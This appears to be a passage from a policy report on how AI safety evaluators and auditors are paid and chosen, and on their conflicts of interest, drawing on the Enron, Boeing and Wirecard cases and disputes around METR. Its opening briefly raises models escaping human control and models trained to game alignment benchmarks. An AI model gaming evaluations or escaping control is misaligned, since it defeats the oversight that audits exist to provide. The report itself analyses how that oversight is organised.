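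Two competent teams could easily disagree about whether a model might escape human control. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but gives only her own views, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them. Paying auditors for accuracy could do harm here, because it would reward them for agreeing with the second team. An auditor who found a danger that the second team missed would lose money. An overseer would do better to check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence and reasoned well from it.

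The Gujarat regulator also had much more power than most AI regulators. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities to about one in ten of the plants. Illinois can't stop a developer from selling a model because of an auditor's findings, so even an honest audit might not change what the developer does.

### Accountants, aircraft engineers and hiring software

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses Enron as a warning. Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and it ignored signs of fraud. Its total fees from Enron in 2000, about $52 million, were less than 1% of its worldwide revenue, but Enron was a very important client for the Houston office that audited it. The people who carry out a review can therefore depend on a client much more than their employer as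 a whole does.

After the scandal, Congress restricted what other services auditors could sell to their clients and put auditors under a new oversight board. It still let companies hire and pay their own auditors, and it did not require companies to change auditors periodically, which three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported. Oversight can find bad work even though this conflict of interest remains. In the 2023 inspections, the board's staff found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. The board picks many audits because it considers them risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

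Credit ratings allow a more direct comparison of payment models. Duflo and colleagues cite research on two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

The Boeing employees who did part of the certification work on the 737 MAX for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) were reviewing their own employer. They had excellent access, but Boeing decided their pay and promotions. The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the plane describes a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of Boeing employees doing such work perceived undue pressure. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight control software involved in both crashes, which killed 346 people. Congress has since required the FAA to approve the people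 who do this certification work and made it illegal for Boeing's managers to interfere with them. METR's evaluators at Anthropic have a safer arrangement because they work in the company's offices but for a different employer.

New York City's law on hiring software shows that a required audit may not happen. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose staff have had to get a yearly bias audit and publish a summary of it. The employer or the tool's seller picks the auditor. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The employers without a posted report had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgment, and employers decide whether theirs do.

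Enforcement was weak too. In 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. A state that requires AI audits should therefore keep its own list of the developers and models that must be audited.

### Ways to pay for AI reviews

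| Who pays | Who chooses the reviewer | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Can start without a new law | The reviewer wants to keep the client |
| An industry pool | An independent fund | No single company controls the fee | Companies may stop contributing |
| A levy on developers | A regulator | Companies can't withhold the money | The regulator may choose badly |
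| Taxpayers | The government | Needs no money from industry | Budget cuts and low salaries |
| Insurers | The insurer | A missed danger costs the insurer money | It cares only about losses it has to cover |
| Donors | The reviewer, if the developer agrees to access | No fee to lose | Donors have interests of their own |

Most of the laws and pledges so far let the developer pay the reviewer. The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, also has the platform pay but adds restrictions. An auditor can't serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row, sell it related services around the time of the audit, or accept a fee that depends on the result. These rules are sensible, but auditors in Gujarat made up readings even with a three-year limit in place.

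Koivula and Tlaie propose a shared fund instead. Each leading AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, an amount they estimate at $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them between companies. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, could start the fund. That would be quick, but it would give the companies a lot of influence over the rules for choosing assessors. If contributions were voluntary, a company could also leave after a bad report.

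A compulsory levy would solve that problem, and if a regulator also assigned the auditors, this model would be the closest match to the Gujarat experiment. New York already makes large developers pay for the office that administers its AI law, so making them pay for audits too would not be a big step. A developer might fairly object to an auditor that also works for its main rival. The regulator could let the developer reject one auditor for a stated reason, but not keep rejecting auditors until it got a lenient one. This looks like the best model for legally required audits, provided the regulator has enough expertise to recognize a good auditor.

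Insurers have long done this kind of work. Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's TÜV inspection bodies to a fatal boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865. After the explosion, a group of entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. An insurer loses money if its inspector misses a fault. But if a policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer has no financial reason to care whether an AI disaster would do $500 million or $50 billion of damage. Koivula and Tlaie think insurers will also need strong liability laws before they can put much pressure on developers.

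For now, donors pay for much of the best-known work. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. Its supporters include foundations, individual donors and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie called philanthropy unpredictable and insufficient. METR now seems well funded, but its funding doesn't help small groups unknown to donors.

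Reviewers may also receive donations from developers' employees. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of the nonprofit's revenue in 2025 came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all in unconditional donations. Anthropic can't withdraw this money, and the donors may have given it because they want their employer to face strict scrutiny. But many of them probably own Anthropic shares, and Transluce evaluates Anthropic's models. METR doesn't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. Transluce can also accept payment from developers for evaluations if it discloses this, but it had done no paid evaluations as of November 2026.

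An evaluator can also have other business with the company. In its October announcement, Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold its equity or depend on it financially. One of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, also helps other businesses use Claude under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture could easily survive without this work, but Arthur Andersen could also have survived without Enron's business. In its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the developer. Desai adds that a firm shouldn't review safety controls it helped to design.

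### Staff who move between developers and evaluators

Many people who can evaluate a frontier model learned how by working for a frontier developer. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR, and that AI companies and safety officials defend such moves because the field is small and these people are well qualified. Former employees also know which records exist and which questions the company would rather avoid. But they may still have friends at the company, or shares they cannot sell yet.

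A reviewer who hopes to join the developer is more worrying, because the developer could reward a lenient report with a job. Bak-Coleman found such a case in METR's assessment of Anthropic in the fall of 2026, when one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed this in its report. Yet under AEF-1 the evaluators could answer "no" to the relevant question, which covers only concurrent work for the developer or a direct competitor.

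The question also doesn't cover people who have just left a developer or finished consulting for one. A METR employee who had come from OpenAI worked on METR's report on four companies, including OpenAI, but this doesn't appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist. Bak-Coleman compares the standard with the rules of the scientific journal *PNAS*, which asks authors about competing interests over the previous four years.

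A reviewer can also have a conflict of interest through ties to a rival developer. Goodfire, one of the groups OpenAI chose in November, received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. Bak-Coleman found no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. American heart associations are stricter with the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panelist with ties to a competing drug maker may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

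AI evaluators could adopt a similar rule without banning anyone from changing jobs. Staff could immediately report any job talks with a developer and stop working on that developer's assessment. Former employees of a developer could explain how its systems work but leave the conclusions to colleagues. Staff could also be required to wait before joining a company they had reviewed, as some bank examiners are, but this would have a bigger drawback, since some good candidates might turn down evaluation jobs.

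### The dispute over effective altruism

In September 2026 these concerns became part of a political fight. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them donate to or work on preventing AI catastrophes. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that leading figures in the Trump administration had begun attacking the movement. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, writes that critics called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI risk.

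Critics said that some people at METR and other evaluators had close ties to both the movement and the companies they would review. Curi writes that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and that METR takes no money from frontier developers.

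In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities pay for evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for the environmental reviews. He criticizes this structure and how it looks to the public, but doesn't accuse particular evaluators of dishonesty.

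Bass (2026) went much further in a post on X, concluding that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". He called METR financially dependent on Anthropic's success because Good Ventures, a foundation that he says holds more than $7 billion in Anthropic stock, funds much of the network around METR. The evidence doesn't support his conclusion. Good Ventures isn't on METR's published list of supporters, although the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds. Even if some of METR's money did come from Good Ventures, Anthropic couldn't cut it off. A donor's investments may still matter, but they give Anthropic much less control than a contract would.

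The personal ties are harder to dismiss. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. METR instead asks whether a "reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less if METR published every detail of a conflict. Some reasonable people clearly would trust it less, though others would care more about METR's published criticisms of Anthropic.

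The two accusations against METR imply opposite biases. Friends of Anthropic's staff might be too lenient, while people who joined a movement to prevent AI catastrophe might exaggerate the danger. So METR's conclusion that the risk from Anthropic's models was low is more believable if its staff tend to be alarmed about AI, and its view that the same models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold is more believable if they tend to favor Anthropic.

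Other possible reviewers have different interests. Curi mentions the defense contractor Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for paying clients, and Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Booz Allen would want to keep its clients, and Chinese developers would be judging their competitors. An assessment by two groups from different backgrounds would be more convincing than one by either alone, especially if they published their disagreements.

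### Regulators and campaigners have loyalties too

METR's "reasonable person" test also applies to governments. A public inspector doesn't need a developer's fee, but politicians set the agency's budget and may appoint its head. Some of the agency's staff may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry. Many people would trust the American testing center's assessments less because of its informal reports to the White House.

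A regulator can also be loyal to a successful company that doesn't pay it. In 2019, after the *Financial Times* reported accounting irregularities at the German payments company Wirecard, Germany's financial regulator temporarily banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares. It also filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, when it emerged that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably didn't exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for years. The journalists had no special access to the company, but neither Wirecard nor the German government paid them.

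Journalists and campaign groups can have conflicts of interest too. Some publishers sell OpenAI the right to use their articles, while others, including *The New York Times*, have sued it. Campaign groups depend on donors who share their concerns, and a frightening result may bring in more donations than a reassuring one. The Future of Life Institute, which grades developers in its safety index, organized a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. That doesn't make its grades wrong, but readers should know about it, just as they should know that the Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from companies whose products it tests.

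A reviewer's conflicts of interest usually do less damage when anyone can repeat the work. Outsiders can't repeat a government's classified test or an auditor's private interviews, so who hires and pays those reviewers matters much more.
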